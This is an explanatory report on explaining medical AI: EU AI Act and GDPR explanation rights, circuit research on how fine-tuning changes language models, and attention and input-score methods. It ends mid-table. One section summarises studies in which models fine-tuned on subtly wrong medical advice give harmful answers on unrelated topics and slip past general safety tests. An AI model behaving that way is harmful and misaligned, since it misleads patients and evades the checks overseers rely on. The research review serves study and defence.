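The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in August 2024, but most of its requirements were scheduled to start later. Its strictest rules are for high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment. Annex I lists product-safety laws, including the Medical Device Regulation. AI in products covered by those laws is also high-risk if an outside body must assess the product before sale.

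Medical advice software will often fall under Annex I. As Zhang and colleagues explain, EU device law places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or above, and those classes require an outside assessment. An assistant sold for recommending treatment will therefore normally be high-risk. A general chatbot may not be a medical device if its developer does not intend it for medical use, even if doctors use it that way.

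Article 13 requires providers, the companies that develop or market a high-risk system, to make it transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", its technical ability to provide information that explains its output. A provider whose system lacks this ability might have little to write about it, but would still have the general duty to make the output interpretable.

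Article 14 requires providers to design the system for human oversight. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Like FDA's independent-review criterion, this requirement is meant to keep a professional in charge. But an American developer can choose device review instead of enabling independent review, while a European provider of a high-risk system must both support oversight and pass an assessment.

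These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products such as medical devices, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

Older systems may remain exempt for longer. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the requirements will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes substantially after the relevant date, and that the amendment does not define a substantial change. Replacing an assistant's underlying language model, as developers often do, would probably count. It is less clear whether a small fine-tuning update would.

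The duties could also change before they take effect. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* describes a European Commission proposal of December 2025 that would make device law the main framework for medical AI. If the EU adopts it, Articles 13 and 14 may not apply in their present form to medical devices.

### Who can use the right to explanation?

Articles 13 and 14 help hospitals and professionals, while Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

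However, Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, with a few exceptions. It does not apply to AI that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. The woman with heart failure would have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of the advice to stop spironolactone, even if the advice harmed her.

In healthcare, Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, systems that assess risk and set prices for health insurance, and systems for emergency patient triage. A triage tool could be both a medical device and an Annex III system, in which case Article 86 would apply. A private insurer's refusal to pay for a particular drug is less clearly covered, because the insurance entry concerns risk assessment and pricing, not claims.

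Article 86 is tied to Annex III, so the relevant postponed date is 2 December 2027. The right it creates probably has no practical effect until the rules that classify high-risk systems apply, because it depends on them. A claimant might still argue that the right already exists. The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus delayed the sections that classify high-risk systems and set out the duties of providers and deployers, but Article 86 is in a later chapter, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026.

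Even where Article 86 applies, the person affected may learn little about the model from the explanation. Suppose a public authority refuses a patient's request for home care after an AI system ranks it as low priority. The authority could explain that an official considered the ranking and refused the request because the patient can wash and dress without help. This explanation would cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not why the system ranked the request low.

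### Data protection law and the refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied to both medical and non-medical software since May 2018. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a system makes a decision about them without real human involvement and that decision has legal or similarly significant effects.

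The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this right on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit as too poor. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the Court.

The Court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so providing a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to state how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

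The Court also limited trade secrets as a reason to refuse. A company that considers the information secret has to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's and decides how much the individual may see.

The ruling would help a patient if an insurer's system refused treatment automatically. It is less useful when a system advises a doctor, because a doctor who considers the advice and then decides has made a human decision. But whether a decision counts as automated depends on what people do in practice. In an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court decided in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A patient could make a similar argument about a hospital whose doctors almost always follow the assistant.

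The GDPR may also change. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and these were still under negotiation when the AI amendment became law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Who is owed what

| Rule | Who receives what | System or single decision? | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's independent-review criterion | Professionals can review the basis of a recommendation, if the developer wants the exemption | Both | Statute since December 2016, current guidance since January 2026 |
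| ONC's source attributes | Users of certified record software get 31 facts about each predictive tool | System | January 2025 to 28 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Hospitals and other deployers get instructions and output they can interpret | Mainly the system | 2 August 2028 for medical devices, 2 December 2027 for Annex III |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers get the means to interpret and override the output | Both | Same dates as Article 13 |
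| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by certain decisions get an account of the AI's role and the decision's main elements | Single decision | 2 December 2027, on the likelier reading |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | People subject to automated decisions get meaningful information about the logic | Single decision, after C-203/22 | May 2018 |

### Does any of these rules require a faithful explanation?

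The GDPR comes closest to requiring a faithful explanation, because a company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. A persuasive account of some other procedure would not comply. The explanation can still be incomplete. For example, a true statement that a different income would have changed a credit decision describes how the system behaves but leaves out most of the calculation. For a language model, the company would have to establish such a statement by running the model repeatedly, not by asking it.

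FDA's mammogram example also suggests that explanations should be faithful, since professionals need to know which variables influenced the recommendation. But FDA does not describe how to test a developer's account of those variables, so a developer could display the language model's own written reasons without showing that they are faithful.

Article 13 of the AI Act can also impose the same requirement, though less obviously, because it requires the instructions for a high-risk system to be correct. If a provider states in the instructions that the displayed reasons caused the output, and tests show that they did not, the instructions are wrong. The provider could avoid the false claim by describing the reasons as supporting information for the doctor to check, but the hospital would still not know why the model gave its advice.

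Enforcement would depend on what an authority could examine. An authority could tell Dun & Bradstreet to hand over a scoring method, but a court could not tell from a language model's billions of parameters why a patient received a particular piece of advice. In a dispute over the spironolactone recommendation, the court would learn more from running the model with and without the pharmacist's line.

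## Why are these models hard to explain, and what does fine-tuning add?

Older decision-support programs are easier to examine than language models. A programmer may have written a rule that shows a warning when a patient on spironolactone has a potassium above 5.5, and anyone who reads code can find that rule and check it. A language model contains no such rule, and the parameters behind its advice on spironolactone also help produce its answers about tax law and football. Fine-tuning then adjusts some or all of the parameters set during pretraining, often with data from a different organisation.

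### Training data that outsiders cannot trace

If a model's parameters don't show where an answer came from, its training text might. Searching that text is manageable for the older clinical classifiers. *Diagnosing Transformers* (Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2023) lists the sources for several of them. BERT's developers used 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, which a person reading 250 words a minute without a break could finish in about 25 years. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) reports that the text for recent models can reach tens of trillions of tokens. The same reader would need more than 50,000 years to read ten trillion tokens.

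Outsiders often don't know what text a model was trained on, either. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gave this as one reason for running most of its experiments on small models with known training data. Downloadable weights, such as those of the Brussels hospital's Qwen model, do not reveal the training text. Some methods estimate which training examples pushed a model towards an output, but they require access to those examples. Even full access would not always identify a single source. Thousands of textbooks, leaflets and web pages probably mention that spironolactone raises potassium, so a model's knowledge of this would not come from any one document.

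### More features than dimensions

Activations are hard to read for a different reason. Researchers often assume that a model represents something recognisable, such as a symptom, as a direction in its activations, and they call that direction a feature. A feature can be measured without interference from the others if its direction is at right angles to all of theirs. But an activation of 768 numbers has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and medicine alone has far more concepts than that. Models appear to fit in more features by letting their directions overlap. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement, called superposition, as compressing many features into a limited number of dimensions.

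A small example has three features in two dimensions. Place them 120 degrees apart, each with a length of 1:

- high potassium: (1, 0)
- weak kidneys: (−0.5, 0.87)
- heart failure: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, multiply the activation by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and add the results. If weak kidneys is the only active feature, reading it gives 1. Reading high potassium gives (−0.5 × 1) + (0.87 × 0) = −0.5, although the correct answer is 0. When several features are active, their directions add up:

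| Patient has | Activation | Reads high potassium | Reads weak kidneys | Reads heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak kidneys only | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| High potassium and weak kidneys | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model can handle the first row because a later step turns negative numbers into zero, leaving only the correct reading. It cannot handle the third, because a patient with all three problems, like the woman on spironolactone, produces the same activation as a patient with none. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

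Real models have many more dimensions than the example. In 768 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions typically interfere by about 1/√768, or 0.04, and training probably keeps features that often occur together further apart. But interference adds up, and with 100 other features active, random interference would typically reach about 0.36. A weak signal for heart failure may therefore be the combined interference of unrelated features. A single entry of the activation also doesn't represent a single feature. In the example, the first entry is part of all three features. Sparse autoencoders, which are small added networks, are meant to separate these overlapping features.

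### Does fine-tuning replace what pretraining taught?

Experiments on small models suggest that fine-tuning mostly doesn't replace the pretrained model's complex internals with something smaller, learned from a dataset the hospital holds. Such a replacement would make the model easier to explain.

Jain and colleagues pretrained small transformers on strings of letters, with tasks such as counting how often the letter "a" occurs. They then fine-tuned the models to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, "b" always occurred exactly once more than "a", so a model could get those answers right by counting the a's and adding one. Models whose pretraining included little counting of "b" learned this shortcut, and did well on new strings only if it still worked.

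The old ability remained in the model after fine-tuning at a low learning rate, which limits how much each batch changes the parameters. Deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count "a" and damaged the new ability. A simple classifier could also still read the number of a's from the activations. Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for the small part that fine-tuning added. The finding depends on the low learning rate, because the old ability did fade in some models that they fine-tuned at a higher one.

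They found something similar in models that write short children's stories. They pretrained the models on stories with plot twists, then fine-tuned them not to write twists. After 30 steps of retraining on twists, between 44% and 88% of the stories had one, depending on the fine-tuning method, compared with 31% for a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to stop suggesting doses for children may therefore not have removed the ability, and further fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose could bring it back.

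A medical model could learn a shortcut like the counting one. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on old records to recommend which drugs to stop, and in nearly every record where a doctor stopped spironolactone, a pharmacist had suggested stopping it. The pretrained model can already find a pharmacist's suggestion in a note. Repeating that suggestion would be like counting the a's and adding one, and the model would score well on the hospital's own records.

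### Old circuits and new connections

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a larger model, Meta's LLaMA-7B, and three fine-tuned versions of it. In their prompts, they described the contents of seven labelled boxes, as in "the apple is in box F", and then asked what one of the boxes contained. They looked for the circuit, the set of model parts that together carry out this task. To find it, they replaced the signal between two parts with the signal from a scrambled prompt and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell.

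The search left 72 attention heads. Some work out where in the text the right object appears, others pass that position along, and a final group fetches the object from there. The researchers then replaced the output of every other head with its average and tested what the 72 heads could do alone:

| Version | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with the 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
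| LLaMA-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Chat conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a low-rank adapter | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all parameters | 82% | 72% |

The original circuit survived fine-tuning and still accounted for most of the models' performance. A new search in the two arithmetic models found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. When the researchers copied the activations of the fetching heads from an arithmetic model into the original LLaMA, the original matched the arithmetic model's accuracy. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism. That training on arithmetic improved the tracking of boxes would be hard to predict from the arithmetic examples alone.

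Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that such studies use tasks that the pretrained model already does well, or fine-tune on general data. They chose maths problems that pretrained models mostly got wrong. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 18% to about 80%. They compared the circuits' parts, and the connections between them, at successive points in training. Connections changed at two to three times the rate of parts, and those that appeared or disappeared were mostly in the middle layers.

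These changes seem to matter for performance. When Wang and colleagues gave larger adapters to the five layers whose connections had changed most, accuracy reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they picked five layers at random.

The two groups disagree less than it appears. Prakash and colleagues mainly compared sets of attention heads, and Wang and colleagues also found that the parts of the circuit stayed largely the same. They still disagree about whether new connections between old parts amount to a new mechanism. The answer probably depends on how well the pretrained model could do the task.

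In medicine, fine-tuning a model to summarise discharge letters, which it can already do, probably strengthens existing circuits. Fine-tuning it to predict readmission from one hospital's coding habits probably creates more new connections, so research on the pretrained model would reveal less about the fine-tuned one. But this is only a guess from toy tasks involving letters, boxes and sums, where researchers know roughly what steps to look for. Those tasks have short inputs and one right answer, whereas a recommendation about a drug may rest on many pages of notes and several competing considerations. The largest model in these studies had 7 billion parameters, while the Brussels assistant has 235 billion.

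### Measuring what fine-tuning contributes to one answer

Circuit studies describe a model's behaviour over hundreds of similar prompts, but a doctor or investigator usually has one prompt and one answer. TuCo (tuning contribution) is a method for that case. It runs the fine-tuned model on the prompt and, at each layer, also passes that layer's input through the matching layer of the pretrained model. The pretrained layer's output is the pretraining component, and the fine-tuning component is what must be added to it to get the fine-tuned layer's output.

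The method then totals each component over all the layers, at the last token of the prompt, and compares their sizes:

TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

P is the total pretraining component, F is the total fine-tuning component, and the bars mean the sum of the entries, ignoring minus signs. If P were (4, −2) and F were (1, 1), their sizes would be 6 and 2, and TuCo would be 2/(6 + 2), or 0.25.

Nuti and colleagues tested whether the size of the fine-tuning component affects a model's behavior by scaling it up and down while the model ran. In one version of Meta's Llama 2, scaling it up by 25% increased agreement with statements of Christian belief by 24%. They also checked whether TuCo is higher for chats, which resemble fine-tuning data, than for web text. In eight of nine models, a random chat had a higher TuCo than a random piece of web text at least 89% of the time.

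If the pretraining component leaves "stop" and "continue" almost equally likely, a small fine-tuning component can determine which one the model outputs. A TuCo of 0.1 therefore doesn't mean that fine-tuning was responsible for a tenth of the advice. TuCo also doesn't identify what fine-tuning contributed, only how much.

The method requires the original pretrained model, so outsiders cannot use it to study most commercial assistants. A hospital that trained its own low-rank adapter on an open model can switch the adapter off to restore the model it started from, and compare the two. That comparison would isolate the effect of the hospital's own fine-tuning, but it would treat the developer's instruction tuning and feedback training as part of the starting point.

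### Reading the traces of fine-tuning

Other methods try to identify what fine-tuning changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking, risky financial advice or bad medical advice. They ran each model and its starting model on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations at the first five tokens. When they added this average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled its fine-tuning data, even when asked for a joke about a barista.

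They then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning was about. The agent identified the general subject or purpose for 91% of the model pairs, asking each pair up to five questions. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

A hospital that buys a fine-tuned open model could use this method to look for training the vendor had not mentioned. A negative result would mean little, however, because the traces weakened when the researchers mixed general text into the fine-tuning data. With equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer identify the subject reliably. The broad fine-tuning that produces a chat assistant left few traces or none. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting, in which the model learns to represent a theme all the time because every example in a narrow dataset shares it.

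Delta-Crosscoder, from Kassem and colleagues, looks for features that differ between a model before and after fine-tuning. It learns one list of features for both versions and reserves 80% of the list for features that may not be shared. It found features that controlled the fine-tuned behaviour in all ten models they tested, while earlier versions of the technique succeeded in at most six.

A method that searches for differences might find some where none exist, so the researchers ran it on two identical copies of a Llama model. For each feature, they computed a score that is 0.5 when the feature is equally strong in both models and moves towards 0 or 1 when it belongs mainly to one of them. All the reserved features scored between 0.492 and 0.506. This suggests that the method doesn't produce false differences, although it is only one test on one model.

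### Five clinical models and a rare cancer grade

Some of the most direct evidence from medicine comes from Hsu and colleagues, who fine-tuned five classifiers of about 110 million parameters on 2,907 prostate cancer pathology reports from the University of California, San Francisco. The hardest task was to extract the primary Gleason grade, which describes how abnormal the most common pattern of cancer cells looks. About 67% of the reports had grade 3, 30% grade 4 and only 3% grade 5, the most aggressive.

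The researchers first froze each pretrained model and trained only a final layer, which shows how much useful information pretraining had left in the activations. They then fine-tuned the whole model. They measured performance with F1, which is higher when a model finds more of the cases in each group and raises fewer false alarms. The best possible score is 1.

| Model | Pretraining text | F1, final layer only | F1, whole model fine-tuned |
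|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | General | 0.371 | 0.858 |
| TNLR | General | 0.271 | 0.763 |
| BioBERT | General, then biomedical | 0.340 | 0.933 |
| Clinical BioBERT | General, then biomedical and clinical | 0.341 | 0.959 |
| PubMedBERT | Biomedical only | 0.387 | 0.770 |

PubMedBERT had the best score before full fine-tuning and almost the worst after it, because it did poorly on the rare grade. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and suggest that pretraining on general text makes a model more robust. Each score is an average of only three runs, and PubMedBERT's varied a good deal from run to run. But the same pattern appeared in a second dataset, where PubMedBERT beat Clinical BioBERT when the groups were equal in size and lost when one group was very rare. A hospital could not have predicted PubMedBERT's fall in the ranking from the fine-tuning data alone, since all five models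 received the same reports.

Fine-tuning made these classifiers easier to inspect in one respect. Each model's final activation has 768 entries, but after fine-tuning, two combinations of these entries captured 95% of the variation between reports on average, so the researchers could plot every report as a point on a two-dimensional chart. Most points formed clusters that matched the grades, and a urologist reviewed the reports that fell outside them. Some were mislabeled, some contained contradictions, and others were cut off before the relevant result. This is a practical way to find bad data and cases that need a human reader, but it doesn't show which words in a report led the model to its grade.

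### Are medical models more reliable than general ones?

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) reports that medically fine-tuned models hallucinated more often than general ones. It compares seven general models with four medical ones on seven tasks, and defines a hallucination as output that is false, illogical or unsupported by authoritative evidence in a way that could alter a clinical decision. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 18.7 to 31.3 percentage points. For Google's MedGemma models, the share ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

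Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal such a gap. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026), a review, gives accuracies of 88.7% for medical models and 85.2% for general ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The review suggests that a model fine-tuned on narrow clinical text relies heavily on the patterns it learned, even when a case is ambiguous. *MedHallu* (2025) adds some support from a related task. When the prompt included the relevant knowledge, general models could outperform medically fine-tuned ones at spotting false answers to medical questions.

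These results don't prove that medical fine-tuning causes hallucinations, because the general group included Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of its time, while the medical group had only four models, some of them much smaller. A fair test would compare the same model before and after medical fine-tuning. The results still show buyers that a medical label doesn't guarantee reliability. They also limit what a hospital can conclude from knowing that a vendor used good medical data.

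### When bad medical advice spreads beyond medicine

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in areas that the training data doesn't cover. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on questions paired with incorrect answers, using separate datasets for health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Training on any one of these datasets produced a model that gave harmful or unethical answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. This matters when people check medical datasets by eye, because they are likely to miss subtle errors.

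*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measures how often a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gives misaligned answers outside medicine. Researchers collected eight answers to each of 168 non-medical prompts and classed 360 of the 1,344 answers (26.8%) as misaligned. The errors in the data seem to be responsible, rather than fine-tuning in general, because harmless versions of the same kinds of dataset do not have a comparable effect (*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, 2026).

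Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and sizes, and possible even with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest there is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping training early avoided it and kept more than 90% of the gain on the intended task. However, those two were DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters. The Brussels assistant belongs to that group, and the hospital plans to fine-tune its own models.

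General safety tests can miss the damage done by fine-tuning on bad data. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers mixed the bad data with other material or followed it with harmless fine-tuning. The models then passed general tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the bad data, which for a medical model are the prompts doctors write.

Pretraining seems to be part of the reason narrow training has such broad effects, though the full explanation is unclear. In models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice, Kassem and colleagues found a feature that controlled the harmful behaviour. Strengthening it in the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on the bad advice, made that model misbehave too. In the medical case, strengthening it often produced risky financial suggestions instead of medical ones. Fine-tuning had apparently activated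 a general tendency that was already present, so the medical examples explain only part of the model's behaviour.

These experiments used deliberately incorrect data, whereas a hospital's records contain scattered mistakes and outdated practice. A rate like 26.8% therefore does not estimate what would happen with hospital records.

### What a hospital can infer from its fine-tuning data

Suppose the hospital treating the woman with heart failure were fine-tuning its assistant on its own medication reviews, and knew nothing about the earlier training. It could still count how often a pharmacist's suggestion came before a decision to stop a drug, to see whether the model could use those suggestions as a shortcut. It could identify rare groups, such as patients taking both spironolactone and ramipril, and test the model on them. It could also find and remove wrong or outdated advice before training.

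But the hospital cannot determine from the data whether the model took the shortcut, which of its behaviours come from pretraining, or whether an ability the hospital tried to remove is gone. The data is also a poor guide to how the model will behave on subjects outside the reviews.

To find the source of the faulty spironolactone advice, the hospital would have to compare the fine-tuned assistant with the model it was built from. It could run both many times on the record with a normal potassium of 4.2 and the pharmacist's old line still in place. If only the fine-tuned assistant usually advises stopping the drug, the hospital's own data is the likely cause, and adding reviews in which doctors rejected a pharmacist's suggestion may correct the fault. If both do, the fault predates the hospital's fine-tuning, and the medication reviews won't explain it.

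## Do attention weights and input scores show what drove a prediction?

Someone has to suspect the pharmacist's old line before they can test whether it caused the advice to stop spironolactone. The patient's record may run to thousands of words, and nobody can rerun the assistant with every possible combination of them removed. Attention weights and input scores might narrow the search. Attention weights are part of the model's own calculation, while input scores come from a separate method that estimates how much each word or finding contributed to the output. Attention weights are a poor guide to what drove a prediction. Input scores have a better foundation, but on language models they are rough estimates, most useful for deciding what to test next.

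### Why attention looked like a free explanation

A model computes its attention weights anyway, so displaying them takes almost no extra computation. Each weight belongs to a particular word, so software can shade a clinical note more darkly where the weights are higher. *From Explainable to Interpretable Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing in Healthcare* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 studies published between 2018 and 2022. Attention was the most common method of explanation, used in 11 studies, while LIME and SHAP, two popular kinds of input score, were used in three each. One of the attention models assigned diagnosis codes to hospital notes and displayed weights for both words and sentences.

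If a model assigns the code for diabetes and the map shades "metformin", a diabetes drug, most readers will assume that the model chose the code because of that word. Three papers in 2019 examined that assumption.

### The dispute of 2019

The models in these experiments were mostly recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word and carries information forward. They had one or two attention layers near the output, far fewer than a transformer has.

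In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should produce different predictions. They tested this on texts that included hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 tokens each, using one model to detect diabetes and another to distinguish acute from chronic anaemia.

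They first ranked the words in each summary by attention and by gradient, a measure of how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word. The average agreement between the two rankings was between 0.38 and 0.47, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It rose to between 0.68 and 0.81 when they replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processed each word separately.

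Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the model alone. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, and also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste", while an alternative map highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction. They found such alternatives for many texts. For summaries of patients with diabetes, however, changing the weights often did change the prediction. They suspect this is because a few words in those summaries are very strong evidence of the disease.

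Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the classification changed. In models that weighted whole sentences, they compared removing the sentence with the highest weight and removing a random one. For 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. They also ranked items by attention or by gradients and removed them from the top until the decision changed. In every model that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients, or better.

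The reply came from Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for every text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They proposed four tests of their own:

- They fixed all the weights to be equal. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for sorting news articles. The news task therefore reveals little about attention, because the model hardly needs it.
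- They retrained the same model from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights already varied a great deal between these versions, which makes the alternative maps less remarkable.
- They transferred the weights to a simple model that processed each word alone. On diabetes it scored 0.404 with equal weights and 0.753 with the original model's weights, so the original weights carried real information about which words matter.
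- They trained complete models to match the original predictions with different weights. This worked, although the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found. The new weights were usually much less useful to the simple model, which scored 0.503 on diabetes.

The two sides partly agree. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that very different attention weights can accompany the same prediction, and they warn researchers against treating an attention map as the one faithful account. They defend attention as a plausible explanation and as a source of information about words. The finding that different weights can accompany the same prediction may also apply to fewer tasks than it first appeared. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not produce alternative weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence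 follows from another. But many clinical classifiers do the kind of classification for which alternatives do exist.

### Why different weights can give the same output

The reason is that an attention step outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, as Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, set out. Suppose that the record gives the high potassium twice, in a laboratory result and in a nurse's note, and that both positions carry the value vector (2, 1):

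0.9 × (2, 1) + 0.1 × (2, 1) = (2, 1)

0.1 × (2, 1) + 0.9 × (2, 1) = (2, 1)

The first set of weights shades the laboratory result on the map and the second shades the nurse's note, but every later step of the model receives the same numbers. A position can also be shaded dark and add nothing, as when its weight is 0.9 and its value vector is (0, 0).

Attention weights are harder to interpret in transformers because each layer mixes the positions again. Suppose the full stop after "potassium 6.1" has an attention weight of 0.8 on "6.1" in the first layer, and the classification marker has a weight of 0.9 on the full stop in the second. A map of the second layer's weights would highlight the full stop. Attention rollout, one of the methods in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), combines the weights of successive layers to trace such paths. Here it would multiply 0.9 by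 0.8 and assign 0.72 to "6.1". Rollout still leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, so it can highlight a position that contributes nothing to the prediction.

### Attention on hospital notes since 2019

Recent work rarely defends attention weights as a sufficient explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, says this use should be treated with caution in medicine, "if not completely discouraged". On general text, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found attention weights clearly weaker than input scores based on Shapley values. A method that combined attention with gradients came close to SHAP.

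Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed clinical test, in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*. They studied models that assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries, including PLM-ICD, a transformer pretrained on biomedical and clinical text that computes separate attention weights for each code. They measured faithfulness by sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is how much performance drops when the model receives only the highlighted words, so a smaller drop indicates a more faithful explanation. Comprehensiveness is how much performance drops when those words are removed, so a larger drop is better.

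When PLM-ICD received only the 200 most heavily weighted tokens, 11% to 16% of the text, its precision fell by 10% on the 50 most common codes and by 25% on the full set. The highlighted words therefore contained most of the information needed for its predictions. But removing them reduced PLM-ICD's performance less than an older model's, probably because PLM-ICD could extract the same information from the rest of the summary. A diagnosis often appears in several places, so highlighting one of them doesn't show that the prediction depended on it.

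The maps also had little overlap with the evidence that medical professionals marked in 150 summaries. Li and colleagues found that PLM-ICD's highlighted words had an overlap score of at most 8.8%, while passages selected by Google's Gemini 2 Flash reached 37.3%. Length explains part of the gap, since the professionals marked only about 13 tokens per code and a list of 200 must include many they did not mark. The Gemini passages were more plausible, but because PLM-ICD assigned the codes, they are evidence for a code and do not show how PLM-ICD chose it.

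### Gradients, LIME and Shapley values

An input score answers a more direct question than an attention weight, namely how the output would change if part of the input changed. The quickest method uses gradients. If token i enters the model as a list of numbers xᵢₖ and y is the output, then its score is

Σₖ xᵢₖ × ∂y/∂xᵢₖ

The last term is the gradient, the rate at which y changes as that number changes. Software can compute the gradients for every token in one backward pass through the model.

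A gradient measures only the effect of very small changes, so it can miss an input's contribution. Suppose a model's output equals the strength of the potassium signal up to 1, then stays at 1. For a patient with a signal of 2, a slight change doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is 0 and potassium gets a score of 0. Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the gradient along the path from a baseline, such as a signal of 0, to the actual value. The gradient is 1 for the first half of this path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives potassium a score of 1, the full change in output.

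LIME doesn't need access to the model's internals. It deletes random sets of words from a note, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple additive formula to the results, giving more influence to versions close to the original. Each word's coefficient in that formula is its score. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIME's scores are not guaranteed to add up to the model's actual prediction.

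Shapley values do have that guarantee. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payment fairly among players, and SHAP is a widely used method for estimating them. For finding i among n findings, the value is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is any set of the other findings, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's output when only the findings in S are present. The formula amounts to adding the findings one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the output changes when finding i is added.

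For the patient with heart failure, take two facts and some invented probabilities that the assistant advises stopping spironolactone:

| Facts in the record | Probability of advising a stop |
|---|---|
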